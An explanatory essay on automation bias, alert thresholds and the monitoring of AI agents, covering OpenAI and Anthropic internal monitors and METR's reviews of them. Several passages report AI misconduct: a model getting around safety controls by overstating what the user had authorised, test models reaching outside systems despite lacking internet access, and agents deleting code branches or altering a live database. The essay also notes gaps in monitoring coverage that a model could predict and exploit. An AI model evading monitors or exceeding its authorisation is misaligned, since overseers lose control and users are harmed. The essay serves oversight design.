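# Alerts that tell human operators an AI system is causing harm, and how automation bias weakens them

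## What alerts about AI systems do, and what automation bias is

An alert about an AI system is a message to a responsible person that the system may be causing harm and needs attention. Organisations rely on such alerts when an AI system makes more decisions than anyone could review one by one. An alert helps only if the person believes it and acts on it. Automation bias makes this less likely. It is the tendency of people who work with automation to rely on its output, or lack of output, over other evidence available to them. Psychologists have documented it since the early 1990s.

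Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as write text, to handle refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message and the delivery record, pays or refuses the claim, and sends the customer a polite explanation. This works well for months. Then the shop switches to a new delivery firm, which marks parcels "delivered" when they reach the local depot. The agent starts refusing refunds to customers whose parcels never arrived. The software doesn't crash, and every refusal is based on a real delivery record and a real clause of the shop's policy.

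Five things now have to happen before those customers get their money. First, a monitor, which is software (often itself an AI model) that examines the agent's decisions, has to detect a problem, perhaps because refusals over missing parcels have tripled. The signal then has to exceed the threshold the shop has set for alerting a person. The alert has to reach the operator, the person who is responsible for watching the agent and can stop, correct or report it. The operator has to judge that the alert is right while the same screen shows the agent's tidy explanation for each refusal. Finally, the operator has to pause the agent, reopen the refused claims and tell whoever manages the delivery contract.

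If each of those five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the shop would catch the problem about 59% of the time. But the steps aren't independent. A threshold low enough to catch the fault early also produces more false alerts, and an operator who has closed forty false alerts this week may not look hard at the next one.

### Outcomes and errors

Suppose the agent decides 10,000 claims in a day and wrongly refuses 100 valid ones. The monitor examines every decision and raises 300 alerts. Each decision falls into one of four categories.

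| | The agent refused a valid claim | The agent decided properly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert: 80 | False alarm: 220 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 20 | Correct silence: 9,680 |

The base rate, the share of all monitored events that are harmful, is 1% here. The precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 out of 300, or about 27%. This monitor catches four fifths of the harmful events, but nearly three out of four of its alerts are false alarms. The operator sees only the alerts, which are the top row of the table. The misses are discovered later, if at all, when a customer complains.

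Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means neither acting nor checking while no alert sounds. An operator may do one without the other. False alarms can make people respond to alerts more slowly or weakly, which is usually called alarm fatigue. An operator with alarm fatigue may ignore every alert and still assume that all is well when none sounds.

An operator makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the monitor raises no alert about the depot parcels and nobody checks. An operator makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice even though contrary evidence was available. For example, the monitor might recommend switching the agent off over a batch of correct refusals, and the operator might do it without opening the delivery records. Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system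 less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Some shops would also have the agent send an approval request, a prompt asking a person to allow or refuse its next action. An operator who approves a wrongful refusal when evidence against it is available also makes a commission error.

These definitions came from simpler settings and don't quite cover the refund case, where the operator can rely on two automated systems, the agent and the monitor, which can disagree. Dismissing a correct alert because the agent's explanation reads well is both a failure of compliance towards the monitor and a commission error towards the agent.

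### Alerts about the world and alerts about an AI system

A cockpit fire warning concerns an engine, and a hospital alarm concerns a patient. The refund alert concerns the conduct of another automated system, one that makes decisions and gives reasons for them. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from alerts and advice about things like engines and patients, so applying it to AI oversight involves some extrapolation.

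Automation bias can lead people to miss signs that a system is causing harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty non-AI accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system's users took its figures as fact despite substantial evidence to the contrary, and preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. The number of accusations was itself a fairly good alert that the system was faulty, but no one in charge treated it as one.

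### How the idea developed

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial process control, described the problem before it had a name. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever remains, including the job of watching the automation. Earlier studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system itself stops working. Bainbridge did not expect the operator to notice after a long period in which everything had run acceptably. She also doubted the standard fix, making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She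 was willing to consider "alarms on alarms" for rare events that someone must catch quickly, but warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. The paper is mainly argument, supported by a handful of studies, but its question about who notices a failed alarm applies almost unchanged to the refund shop's monitor.

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the other engine. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. The term was in print by 1996, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper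 from NASA's Ames Research Center. Two years later Mosier's group defined it as the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this view, people make these errors because relying on a cue takes less effort than looking for themselves.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley placed automation bias within a wider problem, overreliance on automation, which they called misuse. They said misuse could produce both failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Its opposite is disuse, where people neglect automation that would do better than they do. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how far AI models that audit software defer to other tools, false alarms often cause disuse. Attempts to reduce misuse or disuse can therefore cause the other. For example, if a company responds to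 a missed fault by doubling the number of alerts, the operator may mute the monitor.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap heavily and that both depend on where people direct their attention. They saw both as conscious or unconscious responses to overtrust. They also found that the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis.

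Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effort result is probably more useful to anyone running a refund desk, because a shop can remove clicks between an alert and the delivery record much more easily than it can change how its staff feel about AI.

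### Weak and strong automation bias

People may rely on automation to save effort or because they misplace their trust in it, and Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person relies on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has paid attention to that evidence and relies on the cue anyway. "Weak" refers to how little thought the person gives the decision, and weak bias can do as much damage as strong bias.

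At the refund desk, an operator with the weak version of automation bias reads the agent's explanation and closes the alert without opening the depot log. In the strong version, the operator opens the log and sees that the parcel never left the depot, but assumes the agent must have accounted for that somehow and closes the alert.

Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

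Rosbach and colleagues (2025) studied the strong form of automation bias by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases. In the other 38, an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer, and the study reports this as a 7% rate of automation bias. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right, so the chance of accepting wrong advice must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

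A sceptic could object that a pathologist who feels unsure, and who knows the system has a good record, is being sensible rather than biased in deferring to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can really do, regardless of the person's self-confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data underrepresent gig workers, but still defers to it about a gig worker because it has generally been accurate. Feeling unsure does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system on that applicant.

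The loan officer example is convincing, but the pathology figures are weaker evidence. One wrong answer does not show that following the system was a bad policy, and the difference between 38 losses and 29 gains could be due to chance. A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024 provides better support. Among players who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. Playing a game with strangers is very different from an operator's work, but some of these players set aside a judgment they had already formed.

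An outside observer can have trouble telling weak from strong. Laboratory studies also suggest a state in between, where people look at the contradicting information but don't take it in. The shop's records would show that the operator opened the depot log, but not whether the operator read it.

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person could reasonably have obtained the contrary evidence, so they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. The 300 alerts in the table, spread over an eight-hour shift, allow 96 seconds each with no breaks. If checking a delivery record takes five minutes, an operator who skips it isn't biased under this definition, and the fault lies with whoever set up the job. The definition also excludes deference out of fear, as when doctors follow a prescription-monitoring system because departing from it could get them flagged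 as overprescribers. Kahn and colleagues use a broader definition and treat an organisation's training, policies and procedures as one source of the bias, alongside the user and the technical design. The narrower definition seems better for assigning blame, but the difference matters less for preventing harm, since the customer goes without a refund either way.

### What carries over to AI agents

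People have limited attention and prefer less effort, and there is little reason to expect that to change when the system they are monitoring is an AI agent. Bainbridge's operators were also supervising an automatic controller, so their situation resembles the refund desk more closely than that of a pilot hearing a fire warning does.

Other things may not transfer as well. Designers of cockpit warnings know roughly which faults to look for. Bengio and colleagues write that even the developers of general-purpose AI often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. Nobody at the shop had anticipated that the refund agent would count a depot as a doorstep. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the agent's wrongful refusals look just like its proper ones.

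Unlike an engine gauge, an AI agent can give a fluent explanation for every decision, right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. It also cites work in which people given fluent AI assistance had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. The refund agent's explanations seem likely to increase over-reliance, because they lead an operator to confirm in seconds that the record reads "delivered", which is the wrong thing to check.

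AI agents differ from earlier automation in speed only by degree. Bainbridge had already pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions in real time. They can only judge whether the decisions look broadly acceptable, and even that judgement is doubtful if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate. At 10,000 claims a day, the refund agent decides one about every nine seconds, so it decides roughly 35 more while the operator spends five minutes on a single alert. Agents also act directly, which Bengio and colleagues think leaves people fewer chances to intervene before the harm is done.

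Unlike an aircraft crew, who cannot switch off the aircraft in the air, the shop's operator can pause the agent for an afternoon. A queue would build up, but the operator need not be certain that the alert is right before pausing the agent. Bainbridge thought that a process that is simple and cheap to stop should shut down automatically. An agent halfway through a bank transfer or a change to live software may be harder to stop cleanly.

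## How a monitor detects that an AI system is doing harm

Before the operator can decide whether to pause the refund agent, a monitor has to detect some sign that the agent is wrongly refusing refunds. The shop could trace what happened to each parcel, count complaints, look for changes in the agent's inputs and outputs, or have software read the agent's record of what it did and why. Tracing the parcels gives the most direct evidence but takes the longest.

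### Confirmed outcomes

The agent does harm when it refuses a customer whose parcel never came, so the best evidence is confirmation of whether the parcel arrived. Some AI systems get this kind of confirmation through ordinary use, and Huyen (2022) calls these confirmed answers natural labels in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*. For example, if an app predicts a 40-minute drive, the actual driving time shows within the hour whether the app was right.

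The refund shop has no natural labels, so somebody has to phone the customer, ask the delivery firm where it scanned the parcel, and perhaps wait a week in case the parcel turns up. *MLDEMON* (2021), a paper on monitoring AI models after release, deals with cases like this, where good labels are expensive and come only when someone asks an expert for them. If each check takes ten minutes, checking a day's 10,000 claims would take about 208 people working an eight-hour shift.

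So the shop can only check a sample. Checking 500 claims takes about 83 hours of work and can still miss a narrow fault. If the fault affects one claim in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 shows it.

Samples do help detect harms that no single decision would reveal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks. It gives fairness between groups as an example of a job for systemic oversight. If the refund agent turned down rural customers twice as often as city customers with equally good claims, each refusal might look fine by itself.

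### Complaints, appeals and overrides

Complaints arrive within days, and the people who make them know whether their parcel came. But many wrongly refused customers don't complain. If one in five does, 100 wrongful refusals produce 20 complaints, and the shop could halve that number by making the complaint form harder to find. Some complaints will also come from customers who know they were rightly refused. Appeals are better evidence, because a person has looked at the case again, but they take longer and fewer customers make them.

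The shop could also count overrides, which are the times its staff reverse a decision by the agent. An override can come within minutes of the decision. But automation bias lowers the count, so the shop can't tell from a low override rate alone whether the agent is usually right or the staff approve whatever it proposes. If overrides fall in the same month that complaints rise, the second explanation looks more likely.

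### Changes in inputs and outputs

A monitor can compare this week's data with last year's without knowing whether any decision was right. IBM distinguishes data drift, where incoming data stops resembling the model's training data, from concept drift, where the relationship between the input and the outcome being predicted changes. Prediction drift is a change in the model's outputs.

The refund fault is mainly concept drift. The status "delivered" now sometimes means delivered to a depot, but the status field doesn't show the difference. "Delivered" may appear as often as before, so a monitor that only counts statuses could miss the fault.

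The change may still show up in the timing. IBM names the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a common way to look for data drift. For every cut-off, the test compares the share of each sample that falls below it, then takes the widest gap. Suppose 30% of last year's parcels were marked "delivered" within 24 hours of dispatch and 55% of this month's were, because parcels are now marked at the depot, before they reach the doorstep. If no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the result is 0.25. With 500 parcels in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.09 only one time in twenty, so the monitor would report the 0.25 gap as a change. With 10,000 parcels in each, that limit falls to about 0.02, and the shop would start getting reports of changes too small to matter.

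The agent's outputs change quickly too, and refusals over missing parcels would probably rise within a few days of the switch to the new firm. But they might also rise because a fraud ring had found the shop and the agent was rightly refusing its claims. Drift is therefore a reason to check for harm but doesn't prove it. *MLDEMON* takes a similar approach. It treats a large shift in the inputs as a sign that accuracy may have fallen, and aims to track accuracy with as few expert checks as possible. The refund shop could do the same by keeping its audit small while delivery times are steady and enlarging it when they change.

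### The cumulative sum

A weekly audit gives the shop a series of counts, and it needs a rule for when they justify an alert. Factory inspectors have used one such rule, the cumulative sum, since the 1950s. It adds up the excess from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the number of wrongful refusals that the auditor finds in week t, m is the number the auditor normally finds, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold, h. The "max" stops S from going below zero. Without it, S would keep falling during a run of good months, and the alert for a new fault would come later.

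Suppose the auditor picks 500 missing-parcel decisions at random each week and normally finds 10 wrongful refusals. That is 2%, compared with 1% across all the agent's claims, because the agent makes most of its mistakes on missing parcels. The shop sets k at 5 and h at 15. In a normal week the sum is 0 + 10 − 10 − 5 = −5, so S stays at zero. A slightly bad week with 17 wrongful refusals raises S to 2, and a following week with 9 returns it to zero.

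Now the shop moves some of its parcels to the new delivery firm, and the count rises to 20 a week. S grows by 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 each week, so it reaches 15 in week three and 20 in week four. The alert comes in week four because S must exceed 15. If the shop handles 10,000 missing-parcel claims a week, the extra 2% means 200 more wrongly refused customers each week, or about 800 by the time of the alert.

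A worse fault triggers the alert sooner. At 25 a week, S reaches 20 in week two, and a single week with 31 is enough to trigger the alert. A milder fault may never trigger it. If the count stays at 14, S never rises above zero, although the agent is wrongly refusing 40% more of these customers than before. This is a result of the choice of k. A common rule sets k at half the rise that the user wants to catch quickly, so a k of 5 suits a rise of 10.

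The shop can get its alert earlier by lowering h. The false-alarm figures below assume that the true error rate stays at 2% and that the weekly counts vary only from random sampling.

| h | Alert after a rise to 20 a week | Extra wrongful refusals by then | False alarms when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Week 1 | 200 | About every 5 months |
| 5 | Week 2 | 400 | About every 10 years |
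| 10 | Week 3 | 600 | About every 500 years |
| 15 | Week 4 | 800 | Less than once in 10,000 years |

On these figures, an h of 15 looks far too cautious. Raising h from 5 to 15 delays the alarm by two weeks, lets the harm reach 400 more customers, and spares the shop only one false alarm a decade.

Real audits, however, contain human errors as well as random variation. Suppose a trainee auditor misreads the depot codes and reports 22 wrongful refusals in each of two weeks when the true number is still about 10. S rises to 7 and then 14, so the shop gets a false alarm if h is 5 or 10, but not if it is 15. The right threshold therefore depends on how often the shop's auditors make mistakes like this, which can't be calculated from the formula. A shop with careful auditors would probably do better with an h of 5.

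The same sum works on daily complaints, which would shorten the delay from weeks to days. But complaints are only a proxy for harm, so a change to the shop's complaint form could trigger or suppress the alert.

### Monitors that read an agent's record

An AI agent leaves a record of the messages it received, the commands it ran, the results and, with many models, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, called its chain of thought. Simple rules can check some of this immediately, for example by holding any refund above £500. For the rest, companies increasingly use another language model to read the record and judge whether something is wrong.

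The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says good monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Written reasoning helps a monitor most when an action could be either innocent or harmful. A coding agent that deletes a failing test might be clearing out an obsolete file or hiding a fault in its own work, and its reasoning may show which. In July 2025, a large group of researchers argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this reasoning gave developers an unusual opportunity to look for intent to misbehave. They accepted that the method misses some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might not last. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report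 from the UK institute's testing that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected, so monitors can rely less and less on visible reasoning alone.

Even an honest account of the agent's reasoning wouldn't help the refund shop much. It would read something like "the carrier shows this parcel as delivered, so the policy requires a refusal", which accurately describes what the agent did and why. A monitor with the same delivery record and policy would have no reason to object. To find the fault, it would need other evidence, such as the location of the delivery scan.

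A monitor can read records quickly, and one that is fast enough can check an action before the agent carries it out. Most of the published detail, though, is about monitoring that happens afterwards, which AI companies call offline or asynchronous monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual sequence. A monitoring model reviews transcripts of what a company's own agents did and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

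### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents its staff use to write code. The monitor at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. For each conversation, it received everything the agent had read, every command it had run and its written reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest ran on custom or local set-ups. Higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

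The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in the first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of records and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

An alert rate below one in 10,000 is low enough for people to read every flagged case. But the rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most of what it should find. OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor isn't missing most cases is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is useful, but employees report only what they notice. Subtler misbehaviour could escape both the employees and the monitor, and it wouldn't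 be counted as a miss.

If a company uses its newest model to watch agents built on the same model, the monitor and the agents may have the same faults. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the system accepted this concern and said that in practice several monitors, including older models, review each record.

Seven months later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a lower estimate of coverage after examining OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, METR estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models that matched or beat GPT-5.5. The March figure was for coding traffic, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. METR's figure is still the better guide to what OpenAI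 might miss, because it comes from outsiders and concerns the models that could do the most damage.

A monitor can detect harm only in the traffic it reads. If harm were equally common in read and unread traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful events in the traffic it reads would catch only 68% to 85% of all harmful events at METR's coverage.

### Anthropic's internal monitoring and METR's review

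Anthropic reads less of its traffic but has published more about what it leaves out. According to an appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, two models read the records after the event, and each covers most but not all internal users.

Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. It reads all such output from the most common agent software, and a 5% sample of other output that shows signs of tool use. Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts, but only for a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an action with real effects. Anthropic also takes samples of 0.2% or less from other traffic and rechecks whatever Opus 4.6 flags.

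Both models check for serious violations of what the user wanted, deception, deliberate sabotage, weakened security, and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. They also check for anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe listed in the report. As thezvi points out, the threat covered in this part of the report doesn't include honest mistakes or sloppy code. So Anthropic didn't build the system to find faults like the refund agent's, which involves no bad intent.

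The two models produce far more flags than people could read. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises what remains. Anthropic's researchers then read about 50 records a week and escalate some of them. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine detections. thezvi thinks random losses of this kind would be tolerable, because a persistent problem would come up again, but that losses that followed a pattern would be much worse.

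Anthropic says that the monitoring misses some agent use, that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that the monitoring is too easy to disable. A METR staff member who tested the system found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it means the known weaknesses are the worse ones.

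Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which a later model, Mythos 5.1, got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

Other problems went unnoticed in the logs for months. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models that should have had no internet access reached real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic reviewed those in August and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

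These were test runs, so they don't directly measure how well Anthropic monitors everyday internal use. They do show that a complete record doesn't protect anyone until somebody thinks to search it for the right thing. Another disclosure is closer to Bainbridge's worry about who notices when the alarm itself has failed. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the report's section on chemical and biological weapons discloses an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

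The *Risk Report* rates the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, partly because of the monitoring. In October 2026, METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

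Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. The internal version contained examples that the public one leaves out, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

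## Setting the threshold: missed harms, false alarms and rare events

Most monitors produce a score, such as a language model's rating of how suspicious an action looks. Someone has to decide how high the score must be before an operator gets an alert. The refund shop made this kind of choice when it picked h for its weekly audit. The general theory of such choices is called signal detection theory. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it.

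### Overlapping scores

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) introduces the theory with an eye test. Glaucoma usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In the paper's invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no cut-off avoids both false alarms and missed cases. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will wrongly diagnose some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 would catch more of the disease but also produce more false alarms.

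The theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the scores distinguish harmful events from harmless ones, and the criterion is the threshold. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, sensitivity is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"). Better evidence raises d′. Moving the threshold reduces either missed harms or false alarms but increases the other, and d′ stays the same.

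The refund monitor catches 80% of wrongful refusals, so its threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the average score for wrongful refusals. It raises false alarms on 220 of the 9,900 proper decisions, or 2.2%, so the threshold is also 2.01 standard deviations above the average score for proper decisions. The two averages are therefore 2.85 standard deviations apart.

This monitor is good at distinguishing wrongful refusals from proper decisions. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the wrongful refusal would have the higher score about 98% of the time. Swets and colleagues favour this figure as a measure of accuracy because it doesn't depend on the threshold. But it doesn't depend on the base rate either, so a monitor can score 98% even when 73% of its alerts are false, as at the refund shop.

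### The cheapest threshold

Suppose the monitor gives a refusal a certain score. Staying silent is a mistake if the refusal was wrongful, so the expected cost of silence is the chance of that times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of an alert is the chance that the refusal was proper times the cost of a false alarm. The monitor should raise an alert when silence would cost more. If p is the base rate, this works out as a simple rule:

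likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a harmful event is to produce a given score than a harmless event is. Swets and colleagues give a fuller version of the threshold rule, from a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

Suppose a false alarm costs the shop £2 of an operator's time and a missed wrongful refusal does £40 of damage. With a base rate of 1%, the monitor should alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99 × 2/40, or about 5. The shop's current threshold of about 5.3 is close enough. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one on the same monitor, for a day with 100 wrongful refusals among 10,000 claims.

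| Threshold | Wrongful refusals caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 1,127 | 8% | £2,454 |
| Current | 80 | 220 | 27% | £1,240 |
| High | 50 | 22 | 69% | £2,044 |

The lowest-cost threshold of these produces nearly three false alarms for every correct alert. This is consistent with the rule, which at these costs calls for an alert whenever the chance of harm is above about 5%. An alert on a refusal that barely qualifies will therefore be false about 20 times in 21.

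The rule also raises the threshold as harm becomes rarer. If the agent improved until it wrongly refused only one claim in 1,000, the right threshold would be a likelihood ratio of about 50, and the monitor would catch only about half of the remaining wrongful refusals. Lowering the threshold to catch more would cost more in wasted reviews than it saved. The only way to catch more without that cost is to give the monitor better evidence, such as the location of the delivery scan.

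The best threshold depends on what the shop wants to minimise. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, warn against calling a threshold optimal without naming the outcome it is optimal for. Accuracy would be a poor choice here because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify about 99% of claims correctly, more than the refund monitor's 97.6%.

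The costs of a miss and a false alarm are the hardest part of the rule to estimate. A shop can put a rough price on a refused refund, but the cost of an AI agent leaking a password or deleting a customer's records could vary a thousandfold from case to case. Since the rule needs only the ratio of the two costs, an organisation can work out what ratio its current threshold implies. The refund shop's threshold makes sense if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a manager can say whether that sounds right.

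### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

Precision follows from three numbers: the base rate p, the hit rate H (the share of harmful events that trigger an alert) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless events that do). Out of all monitored events, a share p × H are harmful and trigger an alert, and a share (1 − p) × F are harmless and trigger one anyway. So:

precision = p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

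When p is tiny, almost every event is harmless, so even a small F can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts. People tend to overlook this. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

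He was writing about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, with two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in ten entries, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones, for a precision of about 2%. Raising precision to 66% would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

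The hit rate matters much less. If the software caught only 70% of intrusions at that lower false-alarm rate, precision would fall from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector. In published test results, he found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the required rate.

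He used a hypothetical office and assumed that its security officer could cope with about half of all alarms being false, although nobody had tested this in computer security. He thought the assumption was generous, because research on power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm that was wrong that often. His arithmetic does not depend on the assumption. A later section covers how people respond to alerts that are usually wrong.

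Axelsson also pointed out that the answer depends on what counts as one event. He grouped his log entries into tens. A monitor for an AI agent could judge each action or each whole session. Harm is much more common per session than per action, but false alarms also add up over a session. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each session has 100 actions, and the monitor raises false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. If no session has more than one harmful action, counting by session raises the base rate a hundredfold. Precision rises only from about 2% to 2.6%, because about a third of harmless sessions contain a false alarm. It would rise further if false alarms came in clusters.

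The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm seem far more reassuring than it should be. Intrusions are so rare in Axelsson's office that the absence of an alarm would almost always be correct even if the detector were switched off.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

The 0.4% and 17% in that example are real measurements from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes a filter for the company's coding agent. A language model makes a quick yes-or-no check of each action before the agent carries it out. If the check flags the action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it answers.

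Anthropic tuned the quick check to miss few harmful actions. It missed 6.6% of them and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The two checks together flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

Suppose a large company's AI agents take a million actions and one in 10,000 is harmful, so there are 100 harmful actions to find. Suppose also that a person spends five minutes on each alert.

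| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 93 | 83 |
| All alerts | about 85,000 | about 4,080 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |
| Review time | about 7,100 hours | about 340 hours |

With both checks, the company spends about four hours of review for each harmful action it finds. Reviewing everything the quick check flags would find about ten more, at roughly 650 hours each. Whether that is worth it depends on the action. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to change the structure of a live database. Few companies would spend 650 hours to prevent the deletion of an old branch, but some might spend that long to protect the database. A sensible company would probably set a lower threshold for actions that could destroy live data than for other actions.

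Letting the model reason about flagged cases in the second check seems to preserve more sensitivity than a stricter threshold would. If Anthropic had raised the threshold on the quick check until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, that check would have caught only about 59% of harmful actions under the bell-curve model, compared with the 83% that both checks catch together. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured false alarms and misses on different sets of actions.

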